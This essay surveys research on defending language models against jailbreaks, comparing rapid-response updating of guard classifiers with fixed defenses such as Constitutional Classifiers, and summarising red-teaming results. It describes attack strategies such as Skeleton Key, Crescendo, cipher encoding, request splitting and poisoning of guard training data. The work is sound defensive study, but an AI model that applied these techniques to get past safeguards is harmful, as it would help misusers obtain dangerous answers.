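# Rapid response versus static robustness in defending AI models against jailbreaks

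## The argument for adapting after each jailbreak

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer such a request anyway, by surrounding the request with other text. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the think tank CNAS gives the early example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could attach to almost any question the model would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It matters more than a jailbreak that works on only one question, because someone with a long harmful project needs answers to many.

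Many developers back up the model's own refusals with a guard classifier, a separate model that reads the user's input, the main model's output or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A guard on the input runs before the main model responds, so the answer can stream to the user as it is generated. A guard on the output checks what the model actually wrote, but this takes time. Both kinds block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. A developer can always make a guard stricter by accepting more false positives, so a low attack success rate (the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer) means little without the false positive rate.

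A developer who wants to stop jailbreaks can aim for static robustness, meaning a defense that is fixed before release and resists attacks it has never seen. Or the developer can expect some attacks to get through, watch for them after release, and quickly update the defense to block each new jailbreak and its variants. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this alternative and named it jailbreak rapid response. Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) that people commonly think of defense instead as something to finish before deployment, which leaves it unable to react when attackers change their methods.

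### A decade of broken defenses

The case for rapid response starts with image recognition. About ten years before Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response, researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make a classifier get it badly wrong. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed the standard example in a talk that Peng and colleagues cite, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After such a change, it is 99% confident that the photograph shows guacamole.

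Such attacks are simple to construct. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters step by step to reduce its errors, and the attacker uses the same procedure to adjust a picture's pixels and increase the error. Anyone can therefore test a defense automatically, which is an unusual advantage in computer security, yet defenses kept failing. Carlini attacked one presented at a leading security conference that year. It classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, but after he changed one character in the attack code, the attack reduced its accuracy to 5%. On a standard image test, the best defenses' accuracy under attack rose steadily until about 2020 and then leveled off. Carlini counted more than nine thousand papers in ten years and described the result as "very limited progress".

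Peng and colleagues worry that language models are heading the same way. Their example is "circuit breakers", a method introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It disrupts the internal representations that lead a model to harmful output. Peng and colleagues write that such defenses "have been publicly broken within hours of release", but they cite no source for that timing. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, by outside researchers, did report weaknesses in the method a few days after its code came out. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) soon added evidence that the original tests had overestimated the method's robustness.

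The image precedent should probably count for somewhat less than the raw tally suggests. The attacker in those nine thousand papers usually had full access to the model and could alter any pixel, whereas someone typing into a hosted chatbot sees only its replies. Carlini also granted that text may be easier to defend than images, since it offers an attacker far fewer possible inputs. But it is hard to tell whether a defense works. Carlini could judge an image defense in two days and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. He advised the audience to choose a problem that does not require solving adversarial examples first. Rapid response is at least an attempt at that, because its defense can sometimes fail as long as it improves faster than attackers can exploit it.

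*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) gives more direct evidence that fixed guards handle new jailbreaks poorly. Llama Guard, a widely used guard classifier, blocked as few as 12% of attacks when the jailbreak method was absent from its training. The paper suggests this is because such guards learn from harmful requests in plain language, while jailbreaks often disguise theirs. A guard that flagged unfamiliar inputs and learned from them blocked every attack within a median of two updates. Llama Guard also did so when given the same kind of updates, but took about twice as long, so most of the recovery seems to come from the updates themselves.

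### The rapid response cycle

Suppose users discover that a model will answer forbidden questions inside a particular kind of fictional scene. Rapid response begins with the developer looking for such jailbreaks by reviewing past conversations, paying outsiders for reports and reading the forums where people trade them. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognize a harmful answer only after the user has received it, because more careful review, such as human reading, is too slow or too expensive to run live. The method therefore does not prevent the first successful jailbreak, and any protection it offers comes afterwards.

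Once the developer has caught an example, jailbreak proliferation begins. A language model receives the captured prompt, summarizes its strategy, and writes many new prompts that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests. This resembles automated red-teaming, in which a model searches for weaknesses before attackers find them, except that proliferation stays close to an attack that has already been seen. Some of the variants are poor, but the aim is to produce enough good ones for the defense to learn the family of attacks instead of memorizing one prompt.

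The developer then updates the guard classifier. In the version that worked best for Peng and colleagues, the developer retrains it on the captured jailbreak, its variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, then sets the blocking threshold so that the system refuses no more of the training prompts than it did before. Without this threshold adjustment, a guard could look much improved merely by refusing more of everything. The developer then redeploys the guard and resumes monitoring. On the team's own benchmark, just one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate more than 240-fold for those strategies and more than 15-fold for modified forms of them.

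The team draws a modest conclusion from this, calling rapid response "potentially promising". They compared updated guards with the same guards before the update, not with the strongest static defense available, so the work does not show that adapting beats static robustness. They also warn that attackers who learn how the updating works might design jailbreaks around it. The two strategies also overlap, since the adapting guard is a fixed defense between updates, and a more robust guard would leave fewer jailbreaks to respond to. Anthropic has since adopted rapid response as one of several layers of defense.

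### An earlier argument for living with jailbreaks

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had already suggested in January 2024 that a developer might manage misuse without robust models. His *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* argues that a model would probably have to answer hundreds or thousands of questions to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and that a developer who catches even one of them can ban the user and call the police.

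Suppose a catastrophe takes 100 queries, human reviewers can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of traffic, and automated monitors place a given dangerous query in that 0.1% just 5% of the time. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches the user 99.4% of the time even though the monitors miss 95% of dangerous queries. This calculation assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. But a jailbreak that fools the monitors once may well fool them a hundred times in a row, and Greenblatt says the scheme would fail if a user could consistently get past both the model and the monitors. The hope is that bans leave nobody enough attempts to work out how. With hundreds of would-be attackers, one might still get lucky, so Greenblatt suggests a tripwire, such as shutting down the service or sharply tightening it once more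 than three criminal investigations are open.

Greenblatt's optional extras include an automated "quick response system" that would read jailbreaking forums, test the latest jailbreaks and generate new training data for the classifiers, with a human approving each change. This is nearly the same as the cycle described above. Greenblatt thanks Ethan Perez, later one of the rapid response authors, for comments or discussion, and Peng and colleagues thank Buck Shlegeris, who contributed to the Redwood post, for feedback on their project's direction. But Peng and colleagues do not cite the post, and these connections do not prove that one idea came from the other.

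### Four conditions

Peng and colleagues name four conditions for rapid response to reduce misuse in practice. The developer has to identify new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, which is easier if most people who find jailbreaks are harmless and use much the same tricks as the dangerous few. It also has to respond promptly, with procedures and software that can quickly test and ship an update. The update method has to generalize to the changes attackers will make next, and each failure has to be low-stakes.

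A developer can improve detection, speed and method, but not the stakes of a single failure, which depend on the kind of harm. If one answer is enough to cause a disaster, patching the jailbreak afterward can only help prevent later ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases. In a footnote, Greenblatt allows that a model might help an attacker through a few brilliant answers, in which case between 1 and 30 queries would be dangerous. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely for biological weapons but calls it a possible crux. It may become more likely as models improve. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* endorses layered defenses for the near term, but suggests that attackers might need to ask fewer questions once models outperform human experts in dangerous fields.

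In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider how quickly a developer must respond to jailbreaks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. In theirs, a hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month, by cutting off access if nothing else works. They simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices partway through a long project still had a lot of work left. However, the three months come from example settings, and they assume that nobody can cause large-scale harm in less than two weeks. They say a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause such harm in a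 few days, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

### A timing example

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how the two strategies work together. Suppose a jailbreak works for L days before the developer patches it, and the attacker then needs S days to find the next one. The attacker has access for L/(L + S) of the time. A project that needs D days of access therefore takes D × (L + S)/L calendar days, including the search for the first jailbreak.

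Take a project that needs 60 days of access.

| | Next jailbreak takes 2 days to find (S = 2) | Next jailbreak takes 50 days to find (S = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch takes 10 days (L = 10) | 72 days | 360 days |
| Patch takes 1 day (L = 1) | 180 days | 3,060 days |

When patches are slow and the defense is weak, the interruptions barely slow the attacker. Rapid response lowers L, the time to a patch, and static robustness raises S, the time to find a new jailbreak. The delay depends on the ratio between them, so halving L delays the project exactly as much as doubling S. A developer who does both multiplies the two gains, which is how 72 days becomes more than eight years.

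The formula also puts a number on the low-stakes condition by showing when patching stops helping. If the project needs no more than L days of access, the attacker finishes before the first patch arrives, and only S delays them. For example, daily patching does not prevent a harm that takes an afternoon.

*State of Jailbreaks*, by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, gives an idea of realistic values of S by comparing two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the earlier model in about 10 minutes with an attack already in public use, and needed over seven hours to break the later one. That is a large gain, but seven hours is only 0.3 of a day. If every new jailbreak took that long, an attacker facing daily patches would still have access more than three-quarters of the time. This calculation is not a forecast, because it leaves out account bans and because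 professionals are much faster than the novices most plans to prevent misuse focus on. It does suggest that faster patching needs to be combined with robustness against a skilled team.

The example assumes one attacker who uses one jailbreak at a time, and a developer who eventually detects every jailbreak. Attackers who share their jailbreaks shorten S for everyone. An attacker who saves up several before starting can switch to the next on the day a patch is released, so S is zero until they run out. A jailbreak that the developer never detects has no L, and the attacker keeps access. The calculation also holds S constant from one patch to the next, but in practice S depends on the quality of the patch. An attacker can reword the prompt and regain access within an hour if the update blocks only the captured prompt, but needs a new idea if it blocks the whole family of related prompts.

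## What the benchmark experiments found

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure whether an update blocks a whole family of jailbreaks or only the captured prompt. A defense receives a few successful jailbreaks and adapts to them. The team then tests it on new attacks that follow the same strategies, on harmless requests, and on out-of-distribution variants of the strategies, which the defense had no examples of when it adapted.

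### Six attacks on three models

The benchmark covers six attack strategies. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target model complies. ReNeLLM nests the request in another task, such as completing code. In Skeleton Key, the attacker asks the model to add a warning label instead of refusing. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of compliance, Crescendo approaches the topic over several messages, and Cipher encodes the request. The team prepared one variant of each strategy in advance. Cipher's variant, for example, uses a different encoding.

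The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a public collection of things a model should refuse to do. The team drew 100 of them at random to produce the captured examples, a separate 100 to test defenses against the familiar strategies, and another 100 to test them against the variants. A defense therefore cannot score well just by memorizing the requests it trained on.

The target models are GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the guard classifier Llama Guard 2 checks the input to each. Another language model judges whether the answers are harmful. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to ChatGPT, with inappropriate ones filtered out. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the method than about any current product.

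Many-shot jailbreaking failed every time in its original form because the guard detected it. The team altered the attack to get it past the guard, but it still never worked on GPT-4o, so they left out that combination of attack and model.

### Five defenses

All five defenses in the benchmark rely on jailbreak proliferation, in which a model writes new jailbreaks based on captured ones. Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread over different harmful requests. Some attempts didn't make the intended request. One was supposed to ask for a bomb made from household items, but asked for a device to warn the community of an emergency. When Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) reran the method for *Rapid Poison*, GPT and Claude models refused to write the variants, so the researchers used Google's Gemini.

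The defenses use the resulting prompts in different ways:

- **Regular expressions** are patterns that match particular sequences of characters, much like an advanced text search. A language model writes a pattern for each attack prompt and gets up to five tries to make one that catches the attack without matching harmless prompts. The system then blocks any input that matches any of the patterns.
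- **Guard fine-tuning** retrains the guard classifier itself. It takes one pass through the training prompts, which include 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, and adjusts only a small set of added parameters.
- **The embedding defense** turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fits a simple statistical classifier to separate attacks from harmless prompts.
- **The few-shot guard** needs no retraining. For each new input, the system finds the five most similar known attacks and shows them to the guard as examples.
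- **The defense prompt** is a short text that the system adds to the end of the user's message, reminding the main model of its principles. It blocks nothing itself, and works only if the main model then refuses.

### Results after one example

Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on familiar strategies and 93.6% on the variants. These percentages match the earlier figures of 240-fold and 15-fold. A 99.6% cut leaves one in 250 of the original successes, which differs from one in 240 only because of rounding, and a 93.6% cut leaves about one in 16.

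These are relative reductions, so the attack success rate after the update depends on the rate before it. If half of all variant attacks had worked before the update, about 3% would still work afterwards.

The factor of 240 also depends on very few attacks that succeeded after the update. Six strategies, 100 requests and three models, minus the pairing the team left out, make about 1,700 attacks. Even if all of them had worked before the update, a 240-fold cut would leave about seven. Three more successes would have lowered the factor to about 170 but kept the percentage reduction above 99%. The percentage is probably the better figure to remember, but the result on variants matters more than either because a real attacker will change a prompt that stops working.

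Regular expressions also did well on familiar strategies, with a more than 15-fold reduction after one example, but they did much worse on the variants. This would be expected, because they match characters. Attacks that share a template repeat the same phrases, so a pattern that catches one will often catch the rest. But a pattern written for one code will not match a message that uses the same trick with another code. A fine-tuned guard is a language model, so it can pick up features of the strategy that remain when the wording changes.

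The embedding defense was also much less effective against the variants, while the few-shot guard kept more of its effectiveness. The defense prompt sometimes worked better against the variants than against the original attacks. Peng and colleagues note this but do not explain it.

### How much proliferation adds

Peng and colleagues next varied the number of proliferation attempts, with one captured jailbreak per strategy. Without proliferation, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar strategies and variants. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time.

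The guard trained on the same amount of data with or without variants, because the team repeated the captured jailbreaks to make up the difference. The ninefold improvement therefore comes from the variety of the prompts, which suggests that a developer who only adds the captured jailbreaks to the training data would miss most of the benefit.

The other defenses gained less. Regular expressions and the embedding defense roughly halved their attack success rates. The defense prompt did better than both fine-tuning and regular expressions without proliferation, but barely improved when proliferation was added.

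The team also tested models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters for writing the variants. Using the strongest instead of the weakest cut attack success against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Within that range, the number of variants seems to matter more than the capability of the model writing them. Current models are much stronger than those tested, so this part of the method may work better now, if they don't refuse to write the variants.

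### A weak starting point and a passive attacker

The baseline guard for these reductions was probably not strong. In *AdaptiveGuard*'s tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked only 72% of harmful requests in plain language and at most half of those disguised by a jailbreak. A weak guard leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the most informative comparison would be with a strong static defense, such as the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic published a few months later, at the same false positive rate.

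The benchmark also has no attacker who responds to the update. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so the variants represent changes someone might make without knowing what the new guard blocks. A real attacker can submit a prompt, see that it fails, change it and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that robust defenses look easier to build than they are when researchers test them only against fixed attacks. The 93.6% is therefore better evidence that the guard generalizes than that it would keep working against someone trying to beat it.

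Later work includes *DARWIN* (2026), which continuously trains a guard on new attacks developed by an automated attacker. The guard caught an average of 95% of unsafe content on nine safety benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. Because these benchmarks are fixed test sets, the result doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a way past the trained guard.

Peng and colleagues also simplified the problem by training the guard on all six strategies at once, whereas a developer would meet them one after another and update the guard each time. They did not test the updated guard on an entirely new strategy. The results therefore do not show whether many rounds of updates would make a guard more robust in general or only better at blocking the strategies it was trained on.

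### Finding the jailbreak in the first place

RapidResponseBench begins after the developer has caught a successful jailbreak. In practice, the developer first has to find it among a huge number of ordinary conversations. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later.

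Retraining the detector every week reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector labeled the new training data itself, which worked as well as having people label every prompt. The method depends on jailbreaks changing gradually enough for the detector to recognize most of the next week's and learn from them. If an entirely new kind appears, the detector may label it harmless and then train on that wrong label.

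Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a suspicious prompt does. It separates the possible jailbreak from the request inside it, attaches the jailbreak to other questions that a model should refuse, and checks whether a model now answers them. The system caught some new attacks that the retrained detector missed, but overall it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, both at a false positive rate of 1%.

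A false positive rate of 1% is a problem when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a successful jailbreak. Among a million prompts, the system would catch about 960 of the 1,000 jailbreaks but also flag nearly 10,000 harmless prompts, so about ten of every eleven flags would be wrong. Piet and colleagues suggest using the system to flag possible threats for human analysts rather than to retrain a guard automatically. They too assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, and they cover only handwritten, single-message jailbreaks.

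*AdaptiveGuard* takes a simpler approach to detection. It measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of familiar prompts, both safe and unsafe, and flags prompts that are far from both. In tests, it found 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. But an unfamiliar prompt is not necessarily harmful, and a jailbreak in ordinary prose may look familiar enough to avoid being flagged. The share of correct flags would fall in live traffic if jailbreaks were rarer there than in the test.

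### The cost to harmless requests

All five defenses made the system refuse more WildChat requests, though Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable. Fine-tuning raised refusals only slightly, but its training examples of harmless requests were other WildChat messages, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard's adaptation to WildChat partly explains the low refusal rate. The guard may have learned what a typical WildChat message looks like, which would not help a user who writes differently.

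The rerun by Huang and colleagues eases this concern somewhat. They trained a newer guard, Llama Guard 4, on WildChat messages and three of the six attack strategies, then tested it on four sets of harmless requests, two from WildChat and two from elsewhere. The guard blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of them, so training on WildChat did not make it block large numbers of other requests. Still, blocking 3.2% of harmless requests, or about one in 31, would annoy many users of a popular service.

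Average rates can also hide harm to a particular group of users. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, looked for this in activation steering, another kind of repair, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. They paired each jailbreak with harmful rewordings, harmless prompts with the same structure, and harmless prompts with the same alarming words. Some repairs barely changed a model's score on a broad knowledge test but made it refuse many of the harmless prompts that resembled the attack.

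Guard classifiers may not behave the same way, but general chat data would be a poor test of this. ReNeLLM hides harmful requests in coding tasks, so a guard trained to block it might also start blocking ordinary coding requests. That could affect programmers badly while barely changing the average across all WildChat users. The unpoisoned guard in *Rapid Poison* blocked almost no exam questions in formats such as JSON and HTML, which is mildly reassuring, but ReNeLLM was not among the three attacks it was trained on. A developer would do better to test each update on harmless prompts that resemble the attack it blocks.

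### Retrieving examples instead of retraining

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used attacks from RapidResponseBench to test a defense that needs no retraining. The defense keeps a store of 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer adds 100 examples of it, also paired with refusals. For each user message, the system finds the most similar entries and puts up to four of them before the message, along with an instruction to answer safely. This resembles the few-shot guard, except that the examples go to the main model.

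The team tried two strategies from the benchmark and added one that translates the request into another language. The attack success rates below are averages over three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Attack | No defense | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval clearly helps, but Skeleton Key still worked a fifth of the time, and about a third of the time on the Qwen model. Retrieval cut Skeleton Key's success rate by 62% and ReNeLLM's by 83%. Guard fine-tuning, with one captured example instead of 100, averaged a 99.6% reduction on familiar strategies, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and judges. Chen and colleagues argue that their method is better than rapid response because it also covers common attacks from the start, but their experiments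 compare it with two defenses that add fixed text to the prompt, not with a fine-tuned guard.

They also object that frequent fine-tuning is expensive and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The objection about expense is weaker here because Peng and colleagues retrain only the guard, which is much smaller than a leading chatbot. Retrieval also requires extra memory and time for every message, rather than once per update. In one test, it nearly doubled memory use and increased total running time by two-thirds.

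Forgetting is a more reasonable worry, because RapidResponseBench has no sequence of updates that could reveal it. *AdaptiveGuard* did test successive waves of attacks. Its guard scored about 85% on familiar prompts, and the score varied by only 0.4% during the test. The measure combines missed attacks and false alarms. Forgetting was therefore small in that test, although the guard was a tiny model by current standards.

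Retrieval may be most useful as a stopgap. A developer can add examples to the store as soon as someone reports a jailbreak, then remove them once a retrained guard is ready. This would get a first patch out sooner, even if that patch is weaker.

### Attacks on the update process

Peng and colleagues had warned about attackers who learn how the updating works. Their warning proved justified in 2026, when Huang and colleagues found that attackers can corrupt the updated classifier by getting tampered examples into its training data. A developer therefore has to treat every captured jailbreak as untrusted and check both the training data and the updated classifier before release. The jailbreak keeps working while those checks are done.

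## What red-teaming shows about fixed defenses

Peng and colleagues feared that fixed defenses for language models would keep breaking, as defenses for image classifiers had. Two months later, Anthropic published evidence that a fixed defense could do much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described guard classifiers that held up against thousands of hours of red-teaming, meaning authorized attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. Mrinank Sharma, Ethan Perez and Alwin Peng worked on both this paper and the rapid response paper.

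### Training a guard from written rules

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. The chemical weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for both kinds of content. The developer then translates and rewords them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A guard trained without the permitted examples would block too many harmless questions on the same subject.

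This material is used to train two classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The system can therefore check the output without making the user wait for a finished answer.

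Rapid response starts from a captured jailbreak, whereas this method starts from a forbidden subject and tries to cover it before anyone attacks.

### Invited red-teamers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant got answers to six of the ten across all their attempts.

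Many of the higher-scoring attempts mainly exploited the automatic grading. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or prompted very long answers that happened to contain details the grader checked for.

A weapons project has many steps, so a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step leaves a much smaller chance of getting one at every step. Over ten steps, that chance is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that the guards could greatly reduce the help an attacker gets. Their model, like Greenblatt's calculation, assumes that the steps are independent, and a real attacker could keep working on the questions that failed.

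The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which would make it unusable as a product. The team then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these succeeded without the guards and 4.4% with them. Refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, though the increase was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

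The paper's abstract reports the hours of red-teaming and the low overhead close together, but they belong to different systems. No human red-teaming campaign had yet tested the version with low overhead.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and 339 got past the first question. The system held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one. All four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

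Some of the rules made the challenge easier than a real attack. A grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them as attacks came in. The result is therefore a fairly clean measurement of a fixed defense.

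In the earlier timing example with daily patches, an attacker who needed 50 hours per jailbreak instead of seven would have access about a third of the time, down from more than three-quarters. But Anthropic cautions that the guards it later deployed are smaller than those in the challenge and have a lower target for false positives, so they may be easier to break.

### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through harmless text, or have the model answer in substitute words that looked innocent to a guard reading only the output. More training examples would probably not have fixed the second weakness, because the key to the substitution was in the input, which that guard could not see. Patching alone will therefore not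 stop some jailbreaks, which require a new design.

The new design uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so the team added a cheaper guard to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this guard is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity the main model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of their two scores to decide whether to block.

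The team counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries | Refusals in live traffic | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
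| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries, the lowest rate of any version, but one is too few for a reliable ranking. At the original design's rate, that many queries would have produced between three and four, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger, because the three newer systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate. This comparison is also inexact, because the team changed half of the questions and the rewards partway through.

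Nobody in the bounty program found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage version. According to a footnote in the paper, however, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program can therefore miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped team would find.

The final version's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% the team measured when it ran the original design on live traffic for this comparison. Anthropic describes the fall as an 87% drop because it starts from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. The saving in computing costs is more impressive, since the final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

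### Comparing companies

These results all come from Anthropic's tests of its own defenses. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tried the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

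| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5. The true numbers for Grok and Gemini may be higher, because the automatic graders missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgments.

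The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, so the two stronger models do not necessarily break at that price. Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to about three in a thousand could still work. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says the result is "not a certificate of safety". Only two weeks earlier, Fable 5 had returned from a suspension over a cyber jailbreak, which the Center for AI Safety covered in *AISN #76*.

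Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that repeatedly adjust to the model's responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Research on attackers who adapt to a known defense, including an automated method that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026, suggests that even the best-defended systems have universal jailbreaks.

The comparison also shows that an improvement can be limited to one domain. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as vulnerable or more so in the other four domains.

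### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI's own testing also found large differences in how hard systems were to jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The seven-hour figure in the timing example was for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Safeguards against other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get past. Davies has said some companies' latest models take his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

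*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported in May that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the seven hours in the earlier test, but the two tests covered different kinds of harm, so the similar times do not show that progress has stopped.

Peng and colleagues were right that developers would not soon build a defense that stops every attack, but they were probably too pessimistic about how much harder a fixed defense could make attacks. Researchers now often measure robustness by how many hours, queries or dollars an attacker needs to jailbreak a model. This is more informative than asking whether a defense can be broken at all, since a defense that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes a skilled person a week would both count as broken.

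However, these measures are hard to compare. FAR.AI's dollar figures are for an attacker who already has its software, and the hours in Anthropic's and AISI's tests come from skilled people, not novices. All these figures measure the money or time needed to find a jailbreak for the first time, so they do not apply to attackers who get one from someone else. A fixed defense can make a jailbreak harder to find, but once one is found, only an update can make attackers find another.

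The danger of a jailbreak also depends on how good the model's answers are afterward. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. But AISI's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar unguarded model, and Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. Developers should probably not rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse.

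### Fixed defenses that keep changing

The strongest fixed defenses are also designed for frequent updates. A developer can cover a new kind of harm by editing the constitution, generating new training data and retraining the guards. Sharma and colleagues fixed weaknesses this way during development, and they recommend rapid response as a complement for the jailbreaks that still get through. Anthropic says it can use jailbreak proliferation to train a new guard in 30 to 40 minutes.

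Each red-teaming campaign tested a guard that stayed fixed during the test but was the product of earlier attacks and repairs, so it is difficult to credit the results to static robustness alone. Timm and colleagues attribute the most robust safeguards in their comparison to more than a year of such work. A developer that had never responded to jailbreaks would probably not have had a defense this strong.

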